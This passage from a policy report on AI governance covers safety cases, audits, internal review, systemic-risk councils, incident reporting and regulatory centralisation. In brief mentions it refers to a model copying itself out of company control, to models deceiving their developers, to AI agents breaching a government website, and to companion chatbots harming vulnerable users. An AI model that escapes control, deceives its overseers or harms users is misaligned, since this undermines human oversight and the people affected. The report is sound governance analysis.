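- the model failed the tests even when skilled evaluators helped it;
- nobody could cheaply retrain it to succeed.

A critic can challenge any link in the argument. If the tests are harder than real attacks, the model's failure is weak evidence and the top claim loses its support.

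*Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) describes four arguments a developer can make: that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that controls would stop it from causing one, that it is trustworthy even though it could cause harm, or that credible AI advisers judge it safe. Inability is the simplest to test, but the argument no longer holds as models improve. After the Medicare breach, OpenAI could hardly argue that its agents were unable to break into a government website. It would have to show that its controls work, which means testing its own monitoring and security as well as the model.

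All three domains have a place in a safety case. Engineers supply most of the evidence, and lawyers can identify harms the developer has a duty to prevent. Deciding what counts as "safe enough" requires an ethical judgement about how much risk the developer may impose on people who never agreed to it. If engineers write the safety case alone, they will probably set that threshold themselves.

The main weakness of safety cases is that the people writing them usually want to conclude that the system is safe. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the key dangers. The people involved had assumed that an aircraft with decades of service must be safe, so they treated the case as paperwork to confirm this. Haddon-Cave recommended keeping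 safety cases but making them shorter and having people who knew the aircraft write them. He also proposed calling them "risk cases" to discourage writers from starting with the conclusion.

A regulator could similarly require a second team to write the strongest case against releasing an AI model. This would cost more, and the second team would need the same access to the model as the first.

### Outside audits

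An audit brings in someone who didn't build the system. New York City passed an early law requiring such audits in 2021. Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025) explain in *Aiming for AI Interoperability* that employers there may use an automated hiring tool only if it has had an independent bias audit within the past year. The auditor calculates much the same ratio as under the four-fifths rule, but the law sets no pass mark. An employer whose tool had a ratio of 0.4 could publish the figure and keep using the tool without breaking the audit law.

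The early results were poor. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found that only 18 had posted audit reports. Employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers their software, so the researchers couldn't tell how many of the others were breaking it. In December 2025, New York's state comptroller reported that the city's enforcement agency had found one problem among 32 companies where the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations. An audit law evidently needs an inspector who can tell which companies must comply.

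Illinois passed the first state law that requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The voluntary White House accord sets an earlier deadline of 31 December 2026 for internal safety teams and outside auditors. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The companies may therefore choose their auditors a month before the standards for the audits are settled.

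Faveri and colleagues refer to a dataset of more than 1,400 international standards on AI and related subjects, and note that companies don't know which to follow or which firms to hire to check their compliance. A company that can choose both the standard and the auditor can pick an easy combination, and the auditor has little reason to object because it wants to be hired again.

Many people also complain that auditors only check paperwork. An auditor can confirm that a company has a testing policy, that someone ran the tests and that a manager signed the results, without learning whether the tests were any good. This is a serious problem when the auditor has no access to the model.

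Paperwork is still worth checking. Boeing didn't update all its certification documents after it made MCAS more aggressive, and an auditor could have discovered this by comparing the documents with the software. Records also show who approved a release, which makes it harder for everyone to claim that somebody else was responsible. Both benefits depend on comparing the records with the system, so an audit law should guarantee auditors access to the system.

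Singapore has tried to increase the number of people who can do such testing. Its AI assurance sandbox matches companies with independent testers who look for a specific problem in a system the company uses, such as invented facts or discrimination in hiring. Tanner and colleagues report that demand was strong enough to prompt a scheme for accrediting the testers. The programme needed no new legislation, but participation is voluntary, so a company that expects bad results can decline to take part.

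### Frameworks that map rules to tests

Several researchers have drawn up charts of how a legal rule should lead to a test. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance*, propose a sequence in which each layer is narrower and more detailed than the one above it. A law requires fairness, a standard specifies what fairness involves, a procedure sets out how to assess it, tools perform the measurements, and a certificate confirms the result. They applied the sequence to fairness and to the reporting of AI incidents:

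| Layer | Mainly responsible | Fairness | Incident reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laws and policies | Governments, international bodies | EU AI Act, international principles | Some duties for high-risk systems in the EU |
| Standards | Standards organisations | International report on bias, Indian fairness standard | No agreed definition of an incident |
| Assessment procedures | Standards organisations | Indian procedure, others in draft | Each incident database has its own |
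| Tools and metrics | Academics and industry | Several free toolkits | Mostly manual data entry |
| Certification | Developers, auditors | Very few schemes | None |

The chart helps show where a step is missing. With an agreed definition of an AI incident and a standard form for reporting one, OpenAI would have found it harder to report the Medicare breach as an ordinary software flaw, and the staff who opened its email might have alerted the right people sooner.

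A chart can't show whether the steps fit together. Agarwal and Nene list the "disparate impact ratio" as a common fairness metric, so that box in the chart appears complete, but the metric leaves out most of what American lawyers mean by disparate impact. They also favour a Fairness Score that combines several measures into one number. This makes comparison easy but can hide one bad result behind several good ones, just as averaging across rights would. Agarwal, who works for India's telecommunications department, helped devise the score, and the Indian fairness standard that uses it comes from a government telecommunications body. So far the standard covers only data in tables and one common type of machine learning.

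The hourglass model in *Putting AI Ethics into Practice* (Mäntymäki, Minkkinen and colleagues, 2022) is about a single organisation. At the top are laws, ethical principles and outside pressure. These pass through the narrow middle, where managers decide on the organisation's strategy, values and risk tolerance. At the bottom, developers turn those decisions into more than 60 tasks, from checking data quality to assessing effects on fundamental rights.

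In the hourglass model, information also has to travel upwards. Developers report to management on which AI systems the organisation has and how they are doing, and the organisation can in turn try to influence lawmakers. Gasser and Almeida's layered model had no such upward flow inside an organisation. Mäntymäki and colleagues developed the hourglass model with companies and tested it with one large Finnish financial firm, but their article gives no results from the test. They acknowledge that the links between the layers need more work.

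The narrow middle is useful because managers there have to reconcile the demands that reach them. But a manager who is responsible for both meeting the launch date and passing the testers' concerns upwards may put the launch date first and not pass the concerns on.

"Anchors and Hooks" covers how governance documents, most of them from different countries or organisations, relate to each other. Participants in the Brookings discussion considered it in April 2026, and Tanner and colleagues published their summary in July. An anchor is a document that others build on, and a hook is one that connects to it. For example, a reporting framework that grew out of the G7's Hiroshima process is an anchor for work on managing risk, and also a hook when someone connects it to the transparency duties in the AI Act.

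The practical product would be a map showing which requirements in one framework match those in another. A company that follows NIST's risk framework could look up how much of an international management standard it already meets, and use the time saved for better testing. Small organisations would probably gain the most, since they have the fewest people to reconcile overlapping rules.

Participants warned of "anchor inflation", in which so many documents count as foundations that the label is no longer useful. The field already has many documents. The proposal sorts them into layers by how abstract they are, and the number of layers grew from eight in 2020 to 15 in 2025. A map can also link two documents that use the same word in different senses, a risk that *What Does AI Success Look Like?* identified with terms such as "trustworthy" AI, so someone who knows both fields has to check each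 link.

None of these three frameworks comes with evidence that organisations using it catch more problems than those that don't. For now, they are best used as checklists for finding missing steps.

### Joint review inside a company

Inside a company, joint review works best with one file for each system, which a named person opens at the start of the project. Engineers, lawyers and ethicists all add to it and can read each other's entries. With such a file, the insurer's lawyers would have seen that the testers needed data on gender before they advised deleting it. The group should first meet while the design can still change, because in the week before a launch it can do little except accept the product or delay it. Mäntymäki and colleagues place much of the governance work at the design stage for this reason.

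The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models offers one way to divide the work. The code is voluntary, but according to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), companies that sign it agree to assign four responsibilities for serious risks: overseeing how the company handles risk, owning particular risks, supporting and monitoring the owners, and providing assurance that the system works. They must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. An ethicist without computing time, for example, has to rely on the engineers' account of how the model behaves.

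Assigning these responsibilities doesn't settle who can stop a release. Suppose a joint committee finds that a companion chatbot encourages some lonely users to avoid other people, and recommends a delay. If the committee only advises, the head of the product can launch anyway. After this happens a few times, reviewers will learn to ask for small changes they expect to get. Lawyers may advise them to put less in writing, because a record of ignored warnings would help anyone who later sues. The company would then lose the information the committee was supposed to bring together, though customers might still be reassured that the committee exists.

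Even a committee with formal authority can fail to use it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The New York Times in 2024 that Microsoft had tested a new chatbot in India without approval from a safety board it shared with OpenAI, and that the board did nothing to prevent a wider release after finding out. Microsoft disputed the account. OpenAI's decision to hold back a model in September 2026 shows that a company can stop a release when its leaders want to, but outsiders can't tell from this what would happen if reviewers and leaders disagreed.

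Giving every reviewer a veto can block too many acceptable releases. If an engineer, a lawyer and an ethicist each wrongly object to 5 percent of acceptable releases, and their mistakes are independent, together they will block about 14 percent. Managers would soon look for ways around the committee. A temporary hold is probably better. Any of the three could delay a release for, say, two weeks by giving written reasons, and only the company's board could lift the hold sooner or extend it. The board would have to file its own reasons where the outside auditor could read them.

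## Bodies that look for risks across the whole system

A review committee inside a company looks at one product at a time, so it can easily miss a danger that arises when many organisations do the same thing. Suppose a hospital, a bank and an electricity supplier all run important services on the same general-purpose model, and each sensibly plans to switch to a rival model during an outage. If the first model fails for everyone, they will all switch at once, and the rival may not have enough capacity. Anyone who read the three plans together would see the problem, but nobody is responsible for doing so.

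### Governance coordinating committees

In *Coordinating Technology Governance* (2015), published in Issues in Science and Technology, the legal scholar Gary Marchant and the ethicist Wendell Wallach proposed that each emerging technology have a governance coordinating committee to do this kind of work. They compared the committee to the conductor of an orchestra. They saw the need for one in nanotechnology, where several federal agencies, a number of research centres and more than a dozen voluntary programmes were working on the same questions, mostly separately.

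The committee's staff would start by listing the laws, standards, company codes and voluntary programmes that already apply to a technology. They would then compare the list with the risks that scientists, critics and the public raise, and look for gaps. With drones, for example, they might notice that the Federal Aviation Administration wouldn't deal with privacy and surveillance, and ask companies, legislatures and campaign groups how to manage and fund oversight of those issues.

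The committee would have to consider "soft law" first, meaning codes of conduct, standards and other measures without legal force. It could recommend legislation only if soft law wouldn't work. It would have no power to give orders, so its influence would depend on its reputation for fairness and on an implied threat of legislation. If an industry refused to regulate itself, the committee could point out that the law it would otherwise recommend was likely to be more bureaucratic. The strength of that threat would depend on the committee's standing with legislators.

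Marchant and Wallach leave the membership mostly open. They suggest a respected leader, perhaps someone retired from industry, government, the military or a university, and a steering committee that represents government, companies, campaign groups, scientists, social scientists and the public. They don't list lawyers or ethicists, although Marchant is a lawyer and Wallach is an ethicist. They also leave the funding open, but warn against relying on industry alone. An earlier nanotechnology council charged its industry members $50,000 a year, which made some campaign groups reluctant to join.

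No such body existed in 2015, and Marchant and Wallach recommended AI for a pilot because opinions about it weren't yet fixed. *Beyond Cost‐Benefit Analysis in the Governance of Synthetic Biology* later made the same proposal for synthetic biology. In *A Practical Multilevel Governance Framework for Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*, Pöhler, Diepold and Wallach (2024) still discuss the committees' potential. Nobody appears to have built one for AI as proposed.

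Marchant and Wallach acknowledged the most likely reason themselves. A committee without formal power needs money and members to become credible, but it struggles to attract either until it is. They considered the nanotechnology council that charged industry members perhaps the closest attempt at their idea, but it was no longer active by 2015. Two other projects, one on food and biotechnology and one on nanotechnology, published influential reports on gaps in regulation, but each lasted only about six years.

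### The US Financial Stability Oversight Council

Governments have tried a stronger version of the idea in finance. Before the 2008 crisis, companies such as the insurer AIG and the investment bank Lehman Brothers didn't face the same safety rules as ordinary banks, yet their troubles spread through the financial system. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2025), some observers, including regulators, thought that gaps and silos in supervision had kept officials from responding well. Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council in 2010 to look beyond each agency's usual remit.

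The Treasury secretary chairs it. The other nine voting members are the heads of eight federal financial regulators and an independent insurance expert. A separate research office, with 162 staff in 2024, monitors the financial system and can require companies to supply data. The council isn't itself a regulator, and it has used its formal powers rarely:

| Power | Use by November 2025 |
|---|---|
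| Formally recommend that an agency regulate a risky activity | Once, on money market funds in 2012 |
| Recommend which agency should handle a disputed matter | Never |
| Put a financial company that isn't a bank under Federal Reserve supervision | Four companies, all released by 2018 |
| Put payment, clearing and settlement systems under stricter standards | Eight systems, all since 2012 |
| Set aside a consumer protection rule that threatens financial stability | Never |

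The single formal recommendation did lead to new rules. The chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission had reportedly asked for it because most of the other commissioners wouldn't vote for reform. So even a non-binding recommendation can help when someone inside the agency already wants to act.

Putting a company under Federal Reserve supervision was the council's strongest power, and it required a two-thirds vote that included the Treasury secretary. Between 2013 and 2014 the council designated AIG, Prudential, MetLife and GE Capital, the lending arm of General Electric. GE Capital responded roughly as the law's designers might have hoped. It sold 272 billion dollars of assets between 2012 and 2016 and cut its short-term borrowing by 86 percent, and the council released it. But some of those sales may have come before the designation, and AIG had done most of its restructuring before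 its own, according to the Congressional Research Service's *After Prudential, Are There Any Systemically Important Nonbanks?*

MetLife sued instead, and in 2016 a federal court ruled that its designation was "arbitrary and capricious" and overturned it. According to the Congressional Research Service, the court ruled this way because the council hadn't assessed how vulnerable MetLife was to financial distress, hadn't followed its own guidance on how such distress might spread, and hadn't considered what designation would cost. The government appealed, but the first Trump administration dropped the case. In 2018 the council released Prudential too, although the company had grown since its designation.

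The Federal Reserve never finished the stricter rules for these four companies, so designating them never achieved its main purpose. The Congressional Research Service suggests that designation was politically untenable. Because there were only four companies, they could complain that the council had singled them out, and the process was slow and secretive. Designating the eight payment systems caused much less controversy, since their new standards resembled the old ones and they kept the same regulators.

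The council has continued to retreat from designation. Inspectors general found in CIGFO's *Audit of the Financial Stability Oversight Council's Designation of Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026) that the council's designations committee didn't meet between December 2019 and July 2024, although its charter required quarterly meetings. However, no company was under consideration, other committees kept watching for threats, and the inspectors only suggested changing the charter.

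In March 2026, the Financial Stability Oversight Council proposed focusing on risky activities before risky companies, in *Authority To Require Supervision and Regulation of Certain Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026). The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell explains that the council would designate a company only if regulating the activity didn't deal with the risk, and only after comparing the costs and benefits. American Banker's *FSOC guidance sets 'very high' bar for nonbank designation* reports that the head of the agency that supervises national banks, who spoke in favor of the proposal, had worked on MetLife's lawsuit as a private lawyer.

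The research office's budget roughly doubled between 2019 and 2024, but under current plans it would have fewer employees in 2026 than at any time since its first years. Congress has considered abolishing it. None of its directors has served a full six-year term, and it has had no permanent director since 2022. An AI risk office could be treated similarly, because an administration that cuts it in a calm year may leave power before the effects appear.

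### The European Systemic Risk Board

The EU chose a body with less power over companies. It set up the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) (European Union, 2010) after an expert report on the crisis recommended reforming financial supervision. According to Banco de España's *European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB)*, the board has overseen the stability of the whole EU financial system since 2011 but has no binding powers over its members.

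The ESRB issues warnings and recommendations. ESRB's *Recommendations* explains that the recommendations can go to the EU as a whole, member states, the European Commission, or European and national supervisors. Whoever receives one must act on it or explain why not, and the board checks the response. The board can also publish a recommendation to put more pressure on the recipient. A similar duty to act or explain would suit CAISI's test results.

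The board has used these powers more readily than its American counterpart. The ESRB's list shows warnings about housing markets in 2021 and the financial system in general in September 2022, and another warning published in July 2026. Since the board addresses governments and supervisors, it has no equivalent of the designation that MetLife overturned. The disadvantage is that an authority can comply without acting, by justifying its inaction well. It is also hard to tell what a warning achieved, because if no crisis follows, the warning may have worked or there may never have been much danger.

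Access to data was still an issue for the ESRB after more than a decade. Its *Building on a decade of success* (2024), a review by a high-level group, devotes a chapter to the subject.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

The American council coordinates agencies that already have thousands of specialists and legal authority over banks, markets and insurers. An AI council would often have no agency to send its recommendations to. For instance, if it found that companion chatbots were making some adults lonelier, it might have to ask Congress for a new law, and Congress has never acted on the financial council's recommendations.

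Financial regulators also share a unit of measurement. They can add up what one company owes to others and estimate in dollars the losses that would spread if it failed. AI risks have no such common unit. A council might have to compare a small chance of a cyberattack on a power grid with the daily effects of a biased hiring program. If a court required a cost-benefit analysis of either risk, the analysis would be very rough.

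The two financial bodies mainly bring together institutions whose staff were trained in similar subjects. Economists and financial lawyers at different agencies may disagree, but they can understand each other's reports. Neither body had to include ethicists, so their record provides little evidence about whether a council could combine technical, legal and ethical judgement.

After finishing its rule, the American council took over a year to designate its first company. A developer may replace an AI model several times in that period, so the council would do better to examine developers, or widespread practices such as relying on one supplier, rather than particular models.

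### The coordination gap in company safety policies

Leading AI developers publish frontier AI safety policies that describe the dangerous capabilities they test for and the safeguards they will add if a model reaches a certain threshold. Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that these policies concentrate on preventing harm and give too little guidance on what everyone should do if prevention fails. Even if prevention worked 99 percent of the time, a thousand attempts would still produce about ten serious incidents.

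The paper argues from existing literature. Mengesha didn't collect and score a set of policies, so the paper can't show how common the omissions are. Its references are also thin here. They include Anthropic's policy from September 2023 and OpenAI's from April 2025, and the citation for Google DeepMind's policy leads to one from Meta.

Mengesha gives the companies credit for clear internal triggers, named decision-makers and commitments to hold back a model that lacks the required safeguards. The criticism is that each policy deals with one category of hazard at a time and with one company's own decisions. It wouldn't tell anyone what to do if:

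- a cyberattack disabled the safety systems of a biology laboratory;
- criminals used AI agents on a large scale;
- a model copied itself out of a company's control but then failed to improve itself;
- long conversations with a model harmed vulnerable users psychologically.

Mengesha blames this on incentives. A developer that keeps emergency staff on standby or slows a release bears the cost itself, while everyone benefits. Companies also like to keep their plans vague, because a published trigger limits what managers can do later.

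To support the argument, Mengesha cites experiments in which players had to pay jointly to avert a simulated climate catastrophe. They cooperated much less when they didn't know exactly where the danger point was. The lesson for AI is weaker than it looks, because companies would learn from shared emergency plans how others intend to respond, but not where the danger point is.

Three other fields supply the models for a remedy:

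| Field | Existing arrangement | Possible use in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear safety | An international scale for rating events | Officials everywhere could tell at once how serious an incident was |
| Pandemics | A duty on countries to report certain signals within a set time | A developer would raise the alarm before it was sure of the cause |
| Cybersecurity | A lead agency for each sector, in regular contact with operators | A hospital or power company would already know whom to call |

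Drawing on these, Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry. An independent panel would write a set of plausible emergencies. Developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. A public authority would compare the plans and point out gaps and duplication. It would probably notice, for example, that a hospital, a bank and an electricity supplier all intended to switch to the same rival model.

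Companies with good plans might get lighter regulation or access to public computing power. They might also post a bond and lose it if they failed to act when their own trigger was met. A basic version would need only scenarios, willing participants, a reviewing body and regular exercises.

Mengesha's gap is between categories of hazard and between organisations, and has little to do with the division among engineers, lawyers and ethicists. The registry could still help with that division if all three review the plans. Suppose a companion chatbot starts to worsen some users' depression after an update. An engineer would probably plan to withdraw the update, and a lawyer would ask which authorities the company must tell. An ethicist might point out that abruptly changing the chatbot's personality again could distress the people who depend on it most.

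Mengesha lists the proposal's weaknesses. The panel might choose the wrong scenarios, or companies might influence its choice. Participants might file impressive plans that they can't carry out, and everyone might feel safer than they should. Pandemic planning has had a similar problem, as countries' ability to carry out the international health rules has lagged behind their promises. Surprise exercises would be the best check, because a plan that lists an unmonitored inbox as its contact would fail within hours.

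### Incident reports as early warning

Scenarios are guesses about what might go wrong, whereas incident reports describe what already has. A single report lets officials deal with one event, but a large collection can show them that several minor events have the same cause, before that cause produces a major one.

The main legal duties differ in what they cover and who receives the report:

| Duty | Covers | Deadline | Recipient |
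|---|---|---|---|
| California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | State Office of Emergency Services; a suitable public safety authority in urgent cases |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
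| EU AI Act, for the most powerful general-purpose models | Serious incidents | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days for companies that sign the voluntary code | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | Serious incidents | At most 15 days; 10 for a death, 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | National market surveillance authority |

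The last of these duties will matter mostly after December 2027, when the postponed rules for high-risk systems begin to apply.

New York's 72-hour deadline is the shortest general one, but a developer may know very little by then. A short first alert followed by a full report would suit both officials who need to act and analysts who look for patterns. No deadline helps while a developer is unaware of an incident, as OpenAI was at first with the Medicare breach.

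The definitions matter at least as much as the deadlines. California's definition covers deaths and injuries from stolen or uncontrolled models, harm from catastrophic risks, and models that deceive their developers in ways that make catastrophe more likely. The Medicare breach injured nobody, so it might not have qualified. A hiring program that discriminated against thousands of people wouldn't qualify either. The EU's definition includes breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, so the officials who receive reports of technical failures could also learn of legal and ethical harms.

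No public body appears to combine all these reports. Beginning in 2027, California must publish a yearly summary with the companies' identities removed, but it may leave out the details analysts need to match incidents. Suppose a flaw in a popular model causes one incident in California, one in New York and one in Germany. Three offices would each have a single report and could reasonably treat it as a fluke.

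The Atlantic Council wrote in a July 2026 opinion article that organisations report AI incidents inconsistently, if at all, and called for shared categories. The article gives no figures, but the table supports its claim. Shared categories would be fairly easy to adopt, since the offices could keep their own deadlines and powers and add a few common fields to their forms. Sharing the reports themselves would be harder because they may contain trade secrets and details of unfixed security flaws.

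### System-wide bodies in December 2026

Four bodies come closest to looking at AI as a whole:

| | Data | Expertise | Power to make others act |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | Published research | Broad, mainly academic | None |
| Network of government AI institutes | Tests on models that developers share | Mainly technical | None |
| UK Cabinet committee on AI | Whatever departments and the AI Security Institute can supply | Ministers, advised by officials | Over government departments, within existing law |
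| US "Super Intelligence Force" | Agencies' information and companies' voluntary disclosures | Strongest in security; law through some members | Through the president and members who run agencies |

The UN General Assembly created its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. The panel's 40 members serve in a personal capacity and summarise existing research for governments without telling them what to do. The panel can collect findings from several fields, which is useful when researchers in one field don't read another's papers. But it has no right to companies' internal records, so it may learn of a danger only after someone publishes research on it.

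The network of government institutes dates from 2024. Its members, which include the American and British institutes, have tested models together to make their methods more comparable. They can see systems that academics can't, but only if developers agree and no government interrupts their access, as the White House interrupted the British institute's in 2026. The Atlantic Council wants such institutes to take on data protection, accountability and incident reporting as well as testing. They would have to hire lawyers and social scientists, and persuade the agencies already responsible for those subjects to share their information.

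Britain's Cabinet committee is too new to judge. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced on 30 November 2026 that he would chair its meetings. It could make departments cooperate, which neither the AI Security Institute nor the regulators' voluntary forum can do. But it can't direct Ofcom's investigations, and it would need new legislation to require a developer to hand over a model.

The American task force has the most powerful members, including the vice president and the defence secretary. President Trump announced it on 4 October, and Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. Its vice chairs are the head of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's research chief and the director of the federal personnel office, as Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports.

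The task force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days to report, so its report is due around mid-February 2027. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reports that the task force asked the president's science advisers to study three areas: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biological and other dual-use risks, and the control of models and accountability for them. Its own report must also cover civil liberties and the possible effects of too much regulation. The list is broad, but 120 days isn't long to study how a hiring program affects people's careers, or how a chatbot affects its users over several years.

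Ethical questions will reach the force mainly through consultation. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence Force' on AI* (2026), the force will hear from consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations as well as companies. The financial council gives its regulators votes, whereas a religious group that objects to companion chatbots will be able to put its case to the force but not vote on the recommendations.

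The force's data will come largely from companies that choose to cooperate. An executive order in June set up another voluntary arrangement, under which developers give government agencies access to their most capable models for 30 days before release and the National Security Agency has a central role (Breaking Defense, 2026). The force's charter includes the question of whether the law should require AI laboratories to report security breaches and attempts to bypass their safeguards, so the force may conclude that voluntary disclosure isn't enough.

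Clayton has compared the mechanisms that might emerge to risk management at the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Federal Reserve. Those agencies can inspect and punish companies, but officials say the task force will leave managing AI risk mainly to industry, according to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) reports that on 3 December the task force and the six companies in the White House accord set deadlines for four of the accord's main goals. CNA quotes the White House as saying the companies "will aim" to have independent board committees review their compliance by 31 January 2027.

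The force could still accomplish a lot, because its members can give orders within their own agencies and reach the president easily, but that closeness also makes it fragile. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, has criticised it for lacking a durable strategy authorised by Congress, and it could be as short-lived as President Carter's regulatory council. The force's work may continue past its deadline, or its functions may pass to an agency. A permanent agency could keep a shared record of incidents for years, but Congress would have to give it the power to compel companies to report them.

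## One central authority or many connected ones

The bodies described so far mostly leave existing overseers in place and try to improve communication between them. Some legislators and governments want to go further and put AI under a single authority. Others doubt that fragmentation needs fixing, because separate overseers can catch each other's mistakes.

People on both sides use "centralisation" to mean several changes. A country could set up one complaints office, create one team of model testers, pass one AI statute, or have one regulator make every decision. It could do any of these without the others, and a good argument for a shared team of testers may not justify a single regulator.

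### The case for a central authority

The most detailed recent argument for a British authority is the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). The committee, drawn from both houses of Parliament, held ten hearings and received more than 70 written submissions. In September 2026 it called the law on AI "patchy and confused" and complained that no single body coordinates the regulators. At least 13 regulators have remits relating to AI, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*.

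The Joint Committee on Human Rights wants an AI Bill and an independent oversight body. According to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*, the body would receive complaints, test AI systems, approve high-risk uses in advance, and order dangerous systems off the market. It would also issue binding codes, punish companies that break them, and order remedies for individuals who can't afford to go to court.

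One premise of the proposal is that some harms fall in nobody's remit. Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like* gives examples from the committee's evidence. Ofcom has indicated that it can't act on discriminatory content online unless the content is criminal. The Human Rights Act binds only public authorities, although private companies develop nearly all AI. Strict liability for defective products covers AI only when it is part of a physical product.

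These gaps are in the statutes, so a new regulator applying the same statutes would face the same gaps. Parliament could extend Ofcom's remit or the liability rules without creating a new body. The case for a new body is stronger where nobody has foreseen the risk, because a body with a general remit could start investigating before Parliament amended the law.

Another premise is that separate regulators duplicate each other's work. Each has to learn how the same models work, and a company may have to answer similar questions several times. Witnesses also told the committee that overlapping roles leave the public unsure where to complain. A single complaints office would fix that confusion, even if it passed every case to an existing regulator.

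Supporters of a central body also want to concentrate technical expertise, which is scarce. Regulators told the committee in February that they needed more money and closer cooperation, and that legal powers alone wouldn't be enough. Merging regulators wouldn't add engineers. It might use the existing ones better, but so might a shared team that tests models for any regulator that asks. The data protection regulator, the ICO, told the committee that it didn't consider AI's challenges to privacy "insurmountable under the current legislation". This evidence isn't neutral, because regulators have an interest in keeping their remits.

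The remaining premise is that companies will choose the most lenient regulator. They have limited room to do this within one country, because the law usually assigns a product to a regulator by what the product does. But a company could market a chatbot for depressed people as a "wellness" app, hoping to avoid the medicines regulator, and a single AI regulator would make that label matter less. Companies also don't always prefer scattered oversight, since one regulator is cheaper to deal with and perhaps easier to influence. OpenAI, for example, has urged Britain to replace its sector-by-sector approach with rules specific to AI and to give the AI Security Institute a central role, Mondaq reports.

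ITPro's *MPs claim AI 'doesn't need' a new regulator* reports that an earlier British inquiry wanted every existing regulator to adapt to AI in its own sector, with a statutory centre to advise them. Alex Sobel, who chairs the Joint Committee on Human Rights, now wants a single regulator with "teeth". In the committee's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), he also said that no country has an approach to AI that is fit for purpose, which, if true, would leave Britain with no proven model to copy.

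The government has not accepted the plan. In its reply, it made no commitment to an AI Bill, an oversight body or legal powers for the AI Security Institute, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up*. The prime minister has instead concentrated on a proposed international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", which would cover human control of AI, disclosure of risks and checks by independent experts.

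Companies have a much wider choice of forum across countries than within one, which is one reason to want an international institution. A week after the British committee reported, Finland and Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Its signatories want mandatory testing before release, independent evaluation and shared reports of serious safety incidents. They also ask UN member states to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene governments when models cross certain capability thresholds.

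Leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission signed at the launch, and more than 30 countries had joined by mid-October. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared the institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). Dafoe included a body of that type among his four institutional models in 2018.

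The call is not binding and doesn't specify the thresholds. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* reports that the United States, China, Britain and France were not among the first signatories. Without American or Chinese cooperation, an inspectorate could examine few frontier models. The call is mostly about technical testing, with one sentence on international law and little on whether a use of AI is right. The institution it describes might therefore centralise technical oversight but leave legal and ethical governance as fragmented as they are now.

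### Overlap and gaps

In 1969 the political scientist Martin Landau challenged the assumption that duplication in government is wasteful. His article *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* applied an idea from reliability engineering. If a machine has two parts that fail independently and needs only one of them to work, it is far more reliable than either part. For example, a car with two separate brake circuits can still stop when one leaks. Similarly, reformers who remove every overlap between agencies leave the public without a backup when an agency makes a mistake.

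This is a defence of overlap and does nothing for gaps. Two agencies that both ignore a hazard are no better than one. Some invented numbers, in the spirit of the earlier formula for residual risk, show why the distinction matters when someone proposes a merger. Suppose there are 1,000 hazards and each agency misses 10 percent of those it examines, independently of the other:

| Arrangement | Hazards that get through |
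|---|---|
| Two agencies both examine the same 900, and nobody examines the other 100 | 109 |
| One merged agency examines all 1,000 | 100 |
| Two agencies both examine the 900, and one of them also takes on the other 100 | 19 |

Merging the agencies covers the neglected hazards but removes the second check, so it hardly helps. Assigning those hazards to an existing agency helps much more. A merged agency could still do better if pooling its staff made it more accurate, but it would have to miss fewer than 2 percent of hazards.

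The example favors redundancy in two ways. It assumes that the agencies' mistakes are independent, which is doubtful if both rely on the same developer's documents. It also counts only missed hazards, although a second check costs money and will sometimes block a harmless product.

Landau's argument therefore supports keeping Ofcom and the ICO separate in a case like Grok, where each could pursue something the other couldn't. But it doesn't address the committee's main complaint, that some people find no regulator will help them. The committee's plan would still preserve some overlap, because the new body would test AI systems while the AI Security Institute continued to test the most powerful models under a statute of its own.

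### Networks of independent bodies

In polycentric governance, several independent decision-making bodies adjust to one another. Its best-known advocate was the political economist Elinor Ostrom, who applied it to climate change in 2010. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) summarises the case for it. Local and national bodies can start work without waiting for a global agreement, try different policies and copy the ones that succeed. Supporters also consider such arrangements more legitimate and more creative than central direction.

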